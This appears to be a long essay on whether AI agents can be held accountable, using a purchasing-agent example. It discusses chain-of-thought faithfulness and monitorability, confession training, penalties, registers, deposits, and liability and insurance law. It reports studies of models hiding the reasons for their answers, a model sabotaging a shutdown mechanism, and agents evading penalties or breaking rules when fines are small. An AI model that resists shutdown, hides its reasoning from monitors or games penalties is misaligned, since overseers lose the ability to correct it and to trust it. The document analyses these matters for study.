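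Keshet's idea of commitment still suggests a useful test, which is whether an agent that makes a promise can later recognise that it has kept or broken it, as a person can. Suppose the purchasing agent writes on Monday that it will stop using a certain supplier. If it starts afresh on Thursday with no record of Monday, nothing is left of the promise. The company could save the promise in a file that the agent reads each morning, but the promise would then last only as long as someone kept it there, and it would begin to look like the company's commitment.

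Commitment also affects how much an agent's statements count as reasons. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking responsibility for defending it and acting consistently with it. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old walks into a room and confidently announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and leave. The child has said the words without grasping what they commit a speaker to. Sparrow and Flenady think that machines can't take on this responsibility, so they can't testify, and their outputs can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

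In their view, machines can't be responsible because people tell remorse from its imitation partly by faces and bodies, which machines lack in the relevant sense. They ask what it would mean to say that something like a filing cabinet felt remorse. They admit this explanation is controversial, but their argument depends only on the more widely held premise that machines are not moral agents.

Their conclusion is too strong if it means that nobody can learn anything from a machine's statement until a person vouches for it. A thermometer can't testify either, but its reading is good evidence for anyone who has found it accurate. The conclusion is more convincing about reasons that one party owes another. If the agent tells a supplier that its bid arrived late, the supplier has some evidence that it did, but will still need the company to vouch for that reason if it wants to dispute the decision.

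This also limits what an agent can achieve by accepting responsibility. Pettit thinks a person takes on responsibility by going along with others' assumption that she could have done better and making no excuse. The purchasing agent can easily write "I take full responsibility for the chairs," but those words, like the toddler's warning, count for little unless something in its later conduct depends on them.

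### Agents that somebody designed

Another objection is that even an agent with all the right capacities would lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, because of its history. Hakli and Mäkelä argue this about robots in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that a person whose values someone else has secretly implanted isn't autonomous, however sensibly she acts on them afterwards. Courtenage similarly compares design to covert manipulation, because designers determine in advance the beliefs and desires from which a machine chooses. If the purchasing agent's maker gave it a hidden preference for the maker's own subsidiary, the agent might weigh every bid carefully and still be serving the maker's purpose.

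Companies seem to face the same objection, since their founders also design them for a purpose. Courtenage replies that a company's choices depend on human members who exercise their own free judgement, whereas a machine has no such members. Courtenage allows one exception, for a machine whose design is so general that it influences particular choices too little to count as manipulation.

People don't choose their genes or upbringing either, and List observes that a judge doesn't require a defendant to have controlled everything that formed her character. So anyone who makes the objection has to explain why being designed undermines responsibility more than being brought up does. A plausible answer is that a manipulator aims at particular choices and gets them. But on Matthias's account, the makers of learning machines don't have that kind of control over what the machines do. If makers do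 control an agent's choices, the agent may have an excuse, but the makers can then answer for those choices, so there is no responsibility gap. If they don't, the comparison with manipulation is weaker. The most realistic case is probably in between, where a maker implants a value without foreseeing where it will lead.

The objection also concerns blame more than explanation. A woman who discovers that a cult shaped her values may not deserve blame for what she did as a member, but she can still say truthfully what she did and why she thought it was justified. Similarly, the purchasing agent could truthfully report a preference for one supplier even if its maker had given it that preference.

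### Vulnerability to other people's responses

In *Find the Gap* (2024), Vallor and Vierkant argue that AI lacks vulnerability, because the people it affects are exposed to it in ways that it isn't exposed to them. They doubt that a lack of knowledge or control sets AI apart, since research in cognitive science suggests that people, too, often have limited insight into what they do and limited control over it. They find promise in theories that justify holding people responsible on the grounds that this helps them become better agents.

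A human buyer who cancels a small supplier's contract by mistake has to take the owner's call, and her anger may upset him for days. An AI purchasing agent that made the same mistake would harm her just as much, but it wouldn't have to face her anger. This may explain why an accurate answer from software can still feel hollow to the person who receives it.

It is less clear that answering for an act requires vulnerability. A dying official with nothing left to lose could give a full and honest account of an old decision, and it would be odd to say that he hadn't answered for it. Vulnerability matters more as a motive for answering honestly. The owner can rely on the human buyer to take some care over what he tells her, because he would be ashamed if she caught him inventing an excuse. Whether penalties could give software a similar motive is a separate question. Without such a motive, people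 need another way to check that what the agent tells them is true.

### Three things an account can offer

If the purchasing agent is asked about the 400 unwanted chairs, it might reply that the supplier was offering a 30% discount on large orders. This reply could give a *plausible justification*, a consideration that would support the order. It could also give a *true explanation*, if the discount led to the order. The agent might add that it will check the number of staff before it buys furniture again, which at least has the form of a *commitment to act differently*.

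A justification for an act can be acceptable even if it isn't the reason the agent acted. Suppose an agent misread a request for 40 chairs, ordered the wrong number, and mentioned a discount only when somebody asked why. Staff might accept the justification and keep the chairs, but the agent would still be misreading requests. A promise to check the number of staff wouldn't fix that either.

People also give plausible reasons that aren't the real ones. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice. It would therefore be unfair to expect perfect self-knowledge from software. But employers have a lifetime's experience of judging when people's explanations are reliable,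 and they can't assume that experience carries over to a language model.

### Whether models' explanations are true

Many current models write out a *chain of thought*, text in which they work through a problem before answering. If this text showed what produced the answer, the company could simply read it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

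Newer models have since replaced both, so these percentages don't describe agents that companies would buy today. The method is still useful because the researchers could tell from the change of answer that the hint had mattered, without relying on the model's explanation. If a "recommended" badge on a supplier's page had the same effect on the purchasing agent, the agent's chain of thought might discuss only price and delivery.

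Asking a model afterwards how it reached an answer has similar problems. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the total while another worked out the final digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the 1. That method gives the correct answer, but it wasn't the one the model had used.

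*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes *why* a model gave an answer from *what steps* it took. The experiment with hints concerns why, and the one with the sum concerns the steps. A supplier who has lost a contract mostly wants to know why, whereas an engineer who wants to stop the agent misreading requests needs the steps. As the paper's title indicates, monitoring a model's chain of thought can fail even when the model needs that reasoning to complete the task.

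Chains of thought can still help an observer predict facts about a model's behaviour. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that observers who read the reasoning did this better than those who saw only the model's actions, and that longer reasoning was typically more revealing. They judged the leading models generally but not perfectly "monitorable". Monitorability is a lower standard than truthfulness, because text can reveal the cause of an action without stating it.

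### Newer models are harder to read

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by a large group of researchers from AI companies, universities and government, called this source of evidence "a new and fragile opportunity". Tests in late 2026 suggest this concern was justified. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

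One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. The institute measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without any written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a student who is strong at competition mathematics about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

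Comparing a few bids is probably easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem, so an agent built on such a model might be able to choose a supplier without writing down any of its reasons. However, the result is about mathematics, and it shows what the model can do without writing, not how often it omits its real reasons.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how different stages of building a model affect how well it reasons without writing and how much it can control the content of its chain of thought. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing. Some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the chain of thought. The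 researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

The finding about control is disappointing because OpenAI had earlier found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and got worse with more training after the initial stage. OpenAI took this as good news, since a model that can't control its reasoning may also be unable to disguise it. If a model can control its reasoning, readers have one less reason to trust that reasoning, though the model won't necessarily disguise it.

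More direct evidence comes from OpenAI's own safety document for Astra, quoted in the blog post *Astra is hard to monitor*. The document reports that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that reasoning becomes less revealing when developers reward a model for the wrong thing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold for this kind of monitoring to work, so the reasoning is unreliable as evidence if any one of them fails.

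These trends create a problem for a scheme based on accountability. If the company let its agent do more only as the agent's explanations became more trustworthy, it might have to give a new model less freedom than the old one, even if the new one made fewer mistakes. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) would probably accept that result, since they argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI should not become more capable if that makes it less open to scrutiny. A company that cared only about good purchases would find it harder to accept.

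### Training models to admit faults

Developers can also train models to report their own failures. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second report after its ordinary answer. In this "confession", the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow and states whether it followed them. The researchers rewarded the confession only for honesty, and its contents did not affect the reward for the original answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without reporting it in an average of 4.4% of cases.

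This is encouraging, especially for a company that wants to hear about mistakes before its suppliers do. But a model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't detected. A purchasing agent that misread 40 as 400 might sincerely report that it had followed its instructions. Even when an agent admits that it exceeded its spending limit, its confession might not explain why.

The method works by not penalizing confessions, which could conflict with holding the agent to account. If the company lowered the agent's level after each confession, and the developer used those decisions as a signal in further training, the agent would learn that honesty is punished. Hospitals and airlines face a similar problem, so they often protect staff from punishment when they report their own errors.

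### What answerability requires

An agent is answerable only if the reasons given for its act are its *own*, so a plausible justification isn't enough. A lawyer who had never seen the purchasing agent at work could write an excellent defence of the chairs. That defence might help the company decide whether to keep them, but the company would learn nothing from it about how the agent chooses.

To be answerable, an agent has to give a consideration that actually led it to act and that others can assess as a reason for acting. Even a true explanation may not meet this requirement. An engineer might show that a pattern of activity in the model made the order more likely, but this gives a cause without a justification, like the explanation of someone's height in Smith's example.

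An AI agent doesn't have to promise to act differently in order to answer for what it did. If it chose the more expensive supplier because of the inspectors' report, it can answer the finance department by giving that reason and standing by it. A commitment to change matters when the answer admits a fault, and the company is then better placed than the agent to make one. In Cranefield and Oren's rescue story, the operator's new rule lasts whether or not a robot can make commitments.

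Current agents sometimes meet this standard, but nobody can tell from an explanation alone whether the agent has met it. A company that raised an agent's permission level whenever staff found its explanations satisfying would be rewarding persuasive writing, and a false explanation can be as persuasive as a true one. To reward answerability, the company would need evidence from outside the agent that the explanations were true.

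### What outside logs can supply

The company can get some of that evidence from logs that the agent can't alter, such as those kept by the company's bank or purchasing software. These can record which bids the agent opened, what it ordered, what it paid, which instructions it had and what its spending limit was at the time. Such records are often enough to refute a false account. If the agent writes that it compared five bids but the log shows that it opened only two, staff can reject its account without examining its inner workings.

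Confirming an agent's account is harder. A log showing that the agent opened all five bids is consistent with a careful comparison, but also with a choice it had in effect made after the first. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability in terms of an agent's actions, outputs and other available evidence, so monitorability doesn't depend entirely on written reasoning. But Guan and colleagues' results suggest that monitoring is less effective when observers can see only the agent's actions.

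Logs are more informative if staff can use them to repeat the decision. If the company has saved everything the agent saw, it can run the same version of the model many times, with and without the 30% discount. If the large order for chairs mostly disappears without the discount, the discount probably mattered. Chen and colleagues used the same method with their hints. These reruns show what tends to influence the agent, but not what happened on the day, and the company can't do them if the vendor has withdrawn that version of the model.

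The company may also be unable to record the agent's full reasoning, because the vendor doesn't provide it. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed what vendors offered in May 2026. OpenAI gave customers summaries of a model's reasoning but not the original text. Anthropic had settings for the full text or a summary, but some of its models left the reasoning out by default. Even a perfect log of summaries records only another process's interpretation of the agent's reasoning, and the original reasoning may not have been a true explanation of what the agent did.

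A log can record that the purchasing manager raised the agent's spending limit to £50,000 in March, so a supplier who objects can ask her why she raised it. But the log can't make the agent's reasons good or take the place of someone who defends them.

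## Whether penalties can reach an AI agent

Suppose the logs show that the purchasing agent spent £5,000 without asking when its limit was £500, and that it had no good reason. The company could reprimand an employee who did this, withhold their bonus or dismiss them. It could move the agent down to level 2 or delete it, but whether that would penalise the agent depends on what penalties are for.

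### Four purposes of a penalty

Penalties for people have at least four purposes:

- **Desert:** the wrongdoer gets what he deserves.
- **Deterrence:** the threat of a penalty discourages him and others from doing wrong.
- **Reform:** the penalty changes him so that he behaves better.
- **Protection:** the penalty takes away his power to do more harm.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) give a similar list for AI agents. They think societies should decide which obligations it is useful to give an AI without first settling whether it is conscious. Instead of appealing to desert, they say sanctions may satisfy people's psychological need for justice, which concerns the victims rather than the agent.

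Protection carries over to software most easily. If the company cuts the agent off from the bank account, the agent can't spend money, whatever it wants or feels. But the company has to find every copy with the same fault, because if the agent buys supplies for six branches, stopping one copy leaves the other five running.

Penalties can also reform an AI agent, but people have to make most of the changes. An employee may remember a reprimand and take more care, whereas lowering an agent's permission level doesn't by itself change the model. Someone has to retrain it, rewrite its instructions or save a note that it will read. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the standard machine-learning problem of assigning blame for a mistake to the parts of a system that caused it. That is difficult when one company built the model, another adapted it and a third supplied the data.

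### Penalties and repairs

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argued that software can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. It must be able to respond to its surroundings, change its state without outside prompting, and change the rules that govern those state changes. Observers set a threshold for its behaviour. The agent is morally good if all its actions stay within the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold were the £500 spending limit, a single order for £501 would make the purchasing agent evil.

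Floridi and Sanders call such an agent morally accountable because it is the source of good or evil, but not responsible, because it may lack the mental states that make blame fitting. This is a weaker sense of accountability than Bovens's, since the agent doesn't have to explain anything to anyone. They allow three responses to an agent that does evil: modifying it, disconnecting it from the network or deleting it.

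These look more like repairs than penalties. A penalty has to respond to what a particular wrongdoer did, so it would be unjust to fine a whole department because one clerk ordered too many chairs. But if one copy of the purchasing agent misreads 40 as 400, the company should correct every copy, including those that have never made the mistake, because a repair only has to make future harm less likely.

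Deletion could still be a loss to an agent that acts to keep itself running. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites tests by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often after reading that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. This suggests that some models try to avoid deletion, perhaps only because it would stop them finishing a task. But the tests did not show models behaving better to avoid being shut down.

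If the responses are repairs, it also matters who built the faulty agent. Calling the software accountable doesn't settle whether its designers remain responsible for it when it changes itself. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, discusses this question, as Matthias did.

### Cogley's case for punishing robots

Sparrow held that nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. The philosopher Zac Cogley disagrees in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an article in The Gradient about military robots more sophisticated than any that exist. Cogley argues that such robots would sometimes make mistakes and would need to learn from people's criticism, which would require "machine guilt". This internal state need not be painful, but it would record that an action was wrong and how serious it was, and lead the robot to revise its judgements.

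Cogley thinks a robot with machine guilt could deserve blame, because it could do wrong and admit it, and to blame someone is to mark an action as wrong and invite the wrongdoer to admit it. Cogley accepts that punishment may by definition require harming its target, and so uses "punishment*" for disabling or destroying a robot in a way that condemns what it did. If people punish each other to deter, to educate, to restore trust or to express condemnation, they could have the same reasons to punish* a robot. If they only want to make someone suffer, Cogley thinks that desire is at fault.

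Some evidence suggests that people would hold a machine accountable. Cogley cites an experiment in which a robot called Robovie insisted that players had found only five items in a game when they had found at least seven. Afterwards, 65% of the players held it accountable to some degree, though none said the same of a vending machine. However, the experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, and most players thought it was acting on its own. People may therefore be satisfied with blaming a machine when they should blame the person controlling it.

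The most serious objection comes from Cogley's concession, near the end of the essay, that engineers could build the robots to feel machine guilt and correct themselves as soon as someone told them they had done wrong. Punishing* them would then add nothing to their reform, and destroying them would prevent it.

Penalties might still express condemnation. Cogley suggests that an army that punishes* its robots for war crimes shows that it takes its enemies' deaths seriously. But the robots are the army's own equipment, so the army would be condemning the crimes by scrapping something it could replace.

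### When a penalty deters

Deterrence doesn't require anyone to deserve anything. In the standard economic account, which Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, trace to the economist Gary Becker, a rational actor obeys a rule if the expected penalty for breaking it is greater than the expected gain. A penalty therefore deters when:

*chance of the penalty × size of the penalty > gain from breaking the rule*

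Suppose an agent can gain £100 by cheating a customer but has a 0.2 chance of having to pay a £1,000 penalty. The expected penalty is 0.2 × £1,000 = £200, which is enough to deter it.

Suppose the agent can escape 60% of penalties by copying itself and returning under a new identity. The expected penalty then falls to 0.2 × 0.4 × £1,000 = £80, and cheating pays. To deter the agent again, the penalty would have to exceed £1,250, or £10,000 if the agent could escape 95% of penalties.

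Leibo and colleagues say that AI agents lack the "identity friction" of people, who keep their faces and families even if they change their names. They compare an agent that copies itself to a company that closes to avoid its debts and reopens under another name. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that an operator can duplicate an agent's abilities at almost no cost, and that no current standard guarantees that two registered agents are distinct.

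### Registered identities

One remedy is to register agents and tie each to a person or organisation. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), this could help prove that an agent signed a contract on behalf of a particular principal, and could link the agent to others who accept some responsibility for it, such as an insurer. It could also threaten people's privacy, so it may not suit every use. Leibo and colleagues suggest that AI model suppliers could check a register of penalised agents before serving a customer. If a penalised operator created a new agent, the register could list the new agent as on probation.

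A register is useful only if a new entry is worth less than an old one with a good record. Since January 2026, public registries on the Ethereum blockchain have let AI agents rate each other. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that a single top rating was enough to raise the typical rated agent above a trust score of 90 on every blockchain it measured. If a high score is that easy to regain, an agent would lose little by abandoning a bad reputation and registering again.

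Even a hard-won reputation may not deter an agent from stealing. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) presents an economic model in which a better reputation brings an agent more business but also gives it more to steal. In a simplified example with invented figures, an agent handles £1,000 of trade a month for a 2% fee, so it earns £20 a month. It values money a month away at 95% of the same sum now, which makes its future fees worth £20 ÷ 0.05 = £400. If it can steal the whole £1,000 and start again under another name, it does better by stealing. Every extra £100 of trade adds £100 to what it can steal, but only £40 to the value of staying honest. With a 6% fee, its future fees would be worth £1,200, so it would do better by staying honest.

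This matters for graded permission because raising an agent's limit also raises what the agent can gain from misuse. A penalty that deterred the purchasing agent from misusing £500 may not deter it from misusing £50,000.

### Deposits and property

Another remedy is to make the agent pay a deposit that it forfeits if it cheats. In the example with the 2% fee, an £800 deposit would reduce the net gain from stealing to £200. But a deposit also makes honest work less profitable, because the agent loses the return it could have earned on that money elsewhere. If that return was 1% a month, the agent would give up £8 of its £20 monthly income, and its future fees would be worth £240, slightly more than it would gain by stealing. At 2% a month they would be worth only £80, and the agent would steal despite the deposit.

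Deposits also have to be large enough to account for cheating that goes undetected. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of government for economies of AI agents, assumes that it would detect about 80% of cheating and confiscate a third of the deposit each time, so the deposit would have to be about 3.8 times the gain from cheating to deter it. To make false identities expensive, the proposal would also require a registration deposit from each agent of 10% of the job's value, so someone who registered ten agents would have to tie up the job's full value.

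Arbel and colleagues want to give agents property of their own to lose. They distinguish *thin* identity, which connects an agent's action to a human principal, from *thick* identity, which picks out the agent itself. The agent in this sense is whatever set of models and copies pursues the same goals. They show why thick identity matters with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for Betty's wrongdoing, and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, no penalty will deter Betty. If the twins are instead content as long as either succeeds, they count as a single agent, and a court would have to penalise both.

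Arbel and colleagues propose a solution called the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could own property, make contracts and face lawsuits, and it would act only through a digital certificate that its managing agent controlled. Since agents would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, Arbel and colleagues expect the managing agent to share control only with agents that had the same goals. If the A-corp harmed someone, it would have to pay damages, which would leave all its agents with fewer resources.

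Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium" of capital or insurance for AI agents, and find a precedent in Roman law. A Roman slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, called a *peculium*, to do business with, and was liable only up to the fund's value. A digital peculium could compensate victims even if it deterred nobody, but only up to the amount it contained.

### What the agent has to want

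These remedies can deter an agent only if it has the right motives. A register deters only an agent that benefits from keeping its identity. Confiscating property or a deposit deters only an agent that needs money for goals it will still have after the penalty. Arbel and colleagues think penalties can already deter AI agents, because these agents pursue goals and change their methods when one becomes harder to use. For example, if a program runs too slowly on old hardware, an agent may move the work to the cloud.

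This shows that agents take account of obstacles to their current task, but not that they care about their assets once the task is over. An agent that exists for an hour to compare printer prices may have no later goals that a fine could hinder.

Arbel and colleagues also make an argument that depends less on motives. They expect badly run A-corps to waste their money, lose to competitors and close, leaving survivors that behave as though they cared about penalties. Ordinary markets remove some bad companies this way. But selection is slow, and a careless A-corp pays no damages until it has harmed someone.

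The company would pay any deposit for the purchasing agent, just as it would pay a fine. The risk of losing the deposit might well make the company more careful, but the penalty would fall on the company as the agent's owner. The agent would have a reason to avoid the loss only because its task includes saving the company money.

### Experiments with penalties

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested penalties in a simulated town of AI agents that could steal, fight and burn down buildings. Other agents could report these crimes and have the offender sanctioned. In one set of runs, sanctioned agents typically committed another crime within an hour of game time. One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and continued as before. Crime did fall among the other agents when a shared record made reports easier to prove. The researchers used only one family of models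 and had instructed the main offender to cause conflict, so it may have been following its instructions. They also designed the record system they were testing.

*MemeEconomy* (2026) had AI agents compete for popularity by choosing what to post, and removed some of their harmful posts as a penalty. Agents chose harmful content 63.3% of the time after a removal, compared with 34.5% after a round without one, so there is no sign that the penalty deterred them. The removals may not have caused the higher rate, though, because agents that often posted harmful content were also more likely to have posts removed.

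Economists often study penalties with a public goods game, where players choose how much money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. People usually contribute more if they can pay to punish each other. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that the option did not increase cooperation at any model size. Some of its agents punished the player who had contributed the most, which would discourage cooperation in anyone who responded to penalties.

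The experiment by Okamoto and colleagues is closest to the case of the purchasing agent. They asked twelve models to choose a supplier of printer toner under a rule that required an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. When the rule was worded as a command and no fine was mentioned, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied only 34% of the time. When the prompt described a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, it again complied every time.

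This is what Becker's rule predicts for the two fines, since a certain saving of $2,400 outweighs an unlikely fine of the same amount. The rule doesn't explain why a small fine was worse than none. Okamoto and colleagues compare this result to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because the parents saw it as a price. But GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time under the same command, with or without the small fine.

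News of another company's fine worked much better on some models. With a more neutrally worded rule and a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, compared with 92% when the prompt said that a similar company had been fined.

So the threat of a penalty can change what an agent does. But in this experiment the company would have paid the fine, and the models only read about it in a prompt. They may have been weighing costs for their employer, as their instructions told them to. This effect could be useful to a regulator, but it doesn't show that penalising an agent itself can deter it.

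### Accountability as a useful fiction

In *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, Fisher offers a way to call agents accountable without claiming that they really are. Children who pretend that the floor is lava jump from cushion to cushion, although they know the floor is safe. On Fisher's view, people can similarly treat an AI agent as accountable *according to a fiction*. Its developers write most of this fiction when they give the agent a persona, goals and limits. They should make clear to users that the agent is a fictional individual.

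Fisher thinks this fiction could fill responsibility gaps. Under it, the agent might be responsible for harms in specified circumstances, or responsibility might always fall on its developer, deployer or user. Users who know that the agent is fictional may also be less likely to become attached to it or to treat it as an oracle.

Legal fictions do work in some cases. Leibo and colleagues cite maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship, hear a case against it and sell it to pay for the damage it caused. Nobody has to believe the ship did wrong. The procedure is useful because owners are often abroad or hidden behind other companies, while the ship is valuable and in port.

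An AI agent's persona can't be sold to pay compensation, so the fiction that the agent is responsible needs real money behind it. Who sets the terms of that fiction also matters. A developer might prefer terms under which the agent takes the blame, leaving a supplier who lost a contract through the agent's mistake with a claim against a fictional character. If the supplier could instead claim the agent's deposit, she could recover at least some of her loss, but the money would have come from whoever paid the deposit.

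## People and companies that answer for an agent

If a person or company has to pay for an agent's mistakes, their responsibility, rather than the agent's, could justify its permissions. The purchasing agent could then spend £50,000 on its own because its principal will answer for the result. Answering for it might mean paying for harm, explaining the decision to let the agent act, or accepting blame, and a principal who does one of these may not do the others.

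### Liability for another's acts

Courts have long made one party pay for harm that another caused. If a delivery driver on his rounds carelessly knocks down a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the driver's employer, even if the employer chose and trained him well. Lawyers call this *vicarious liability*. They usually justify it on the grounds that the employer profits from the deliveries, controls how drivers work and is more likely than the driver to be able to pay. The same reasons could apply to a company that uses an AI agent.

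But an employer is vicariously liable only for a wrong that the employee committed. If the driver was careful and the cyclist swerved into him, the employer owes nothing. The law doesn't treat software as capable of negligence, so when an AI agent injures someone, it has committed no wrong for which the company could be vicariously liable. The victim has to show that the company itself was careless, or rely on a rule of strict liability like the one List proposes for high-stakes systems.

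This matters less for most of the purchasing agent's mistakes, because liability for breaking a contract is already mostly strict. If the agent wrongly cancels a supplier's contract, the company generally owes damages no matter how carefully it set up the agent. The harder cases involve people who have no contract with the company.

### The law as it stands

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the website said that claims couldn't be made after travel, and the airline refused a refund. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's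 Civil Resolution Tribunal, the adjudicator called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

The airline lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so the ruling doesn't make companies liable for everything their software tells people. The airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was using. A company that could prove it had tested its agent thoroughly might have done better. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating a chatbot as someone's proxy doesn't close the gap in responsibility for what it says, but Moffatt didn't need to close that gap to get the money back.

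The California Legislature has put a similar principle into statute. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, anyone sued for harm from an AI system they developed, modified or used cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 created the section, and Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

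The section stops a company from arguing that it owes nothing because its agent acted by itself, but it does not make anyone liable. Defendants can still bring evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen and other people's share of the fault. A company can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. For the makers of Matthias's learning machines, that argument is nearly the same as the one the section bars. The section's effect will depend on how firmly courts distinguish the two.

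The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault for some kinds of harm caused by defective products, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it still controls the software's updates.

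Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, so a supplier that loses a contract cannot use it to recover the loss. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

These rules take effect after someone has been harmed. They affect how much freedom a company gives its agent only through what the company expects to pay.

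### A company that cannot pay

A company can't pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this makes poor companies careless even when the law holds them fully liable. Suppose a small firm with £100,000 in assets runs an agent that has a 2% chance each year of doing £1 million of harm. For £5,000 a year, the firm could have a person check the agent's riskier actions, which would cut the chance to 1%.

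| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to others | £20,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| What the firm expects to pay, uninsured | £2,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Premium for full cover, if the insurer can check | £20,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Premium for full cover, if the insurer cannot check | £20,000 | £20,000 | £0 |

The precaution prevents £10,000 of expected harm for £5,000, so it is worth taking. But the firm can lose at most its £100,000, so a one-point reduction in the chance of losing that is worth only £1,000 to the firm, and it skips the precaution. Under strict liability, the precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had more than £500,000 to lose.

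A negligence rule would help a little. A firm that took the precaution would then owe nothing after an accident, so taking it would save the whole £2,000, which is still less than £5,000.

The firm won't insure itself voluntarily, because it would pay at least £10,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of £2,000. If the law requires it to insure for the full £1 million, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, the premium is £20,000 without the checks and £10,000 with them. The checks cost £5,000, so the firm now carries them out. If the agent earns it only £8,000 a year, the firm stops using the agent, which is also the right result, since the agent costs more than it brings in.

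All this depends on whether the insurer can check that the firm has taken the precaution. If it can't, it charges £20,000 either way, and the firm loses even the £1,000 incentive it had to be careful. Victims would be compensated, but there would be just as many of them. Making the firm pay part of each claim wouldn't solve this, because the firm still couldn't pay more than £100,000.

Insurers may find it difficult to check precautions for AI agents because a vendor can change the model behind an agent overnight, which could make a yearly inspection, like that of a warehouse's sprinklers, out of date. Insurers also rely on claims arriving more or less independently, as most house fires do, but a fault in one popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers in the same week.

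If insurance did work, the company would have a reason to prefer a £500 limit to a £50,000 one, because the higher limit would cost more to insure. The company would care about the premium because it was liable, but the premium itself would depend on the estimated likelihood and size of the harm.

### Answering without being at fault

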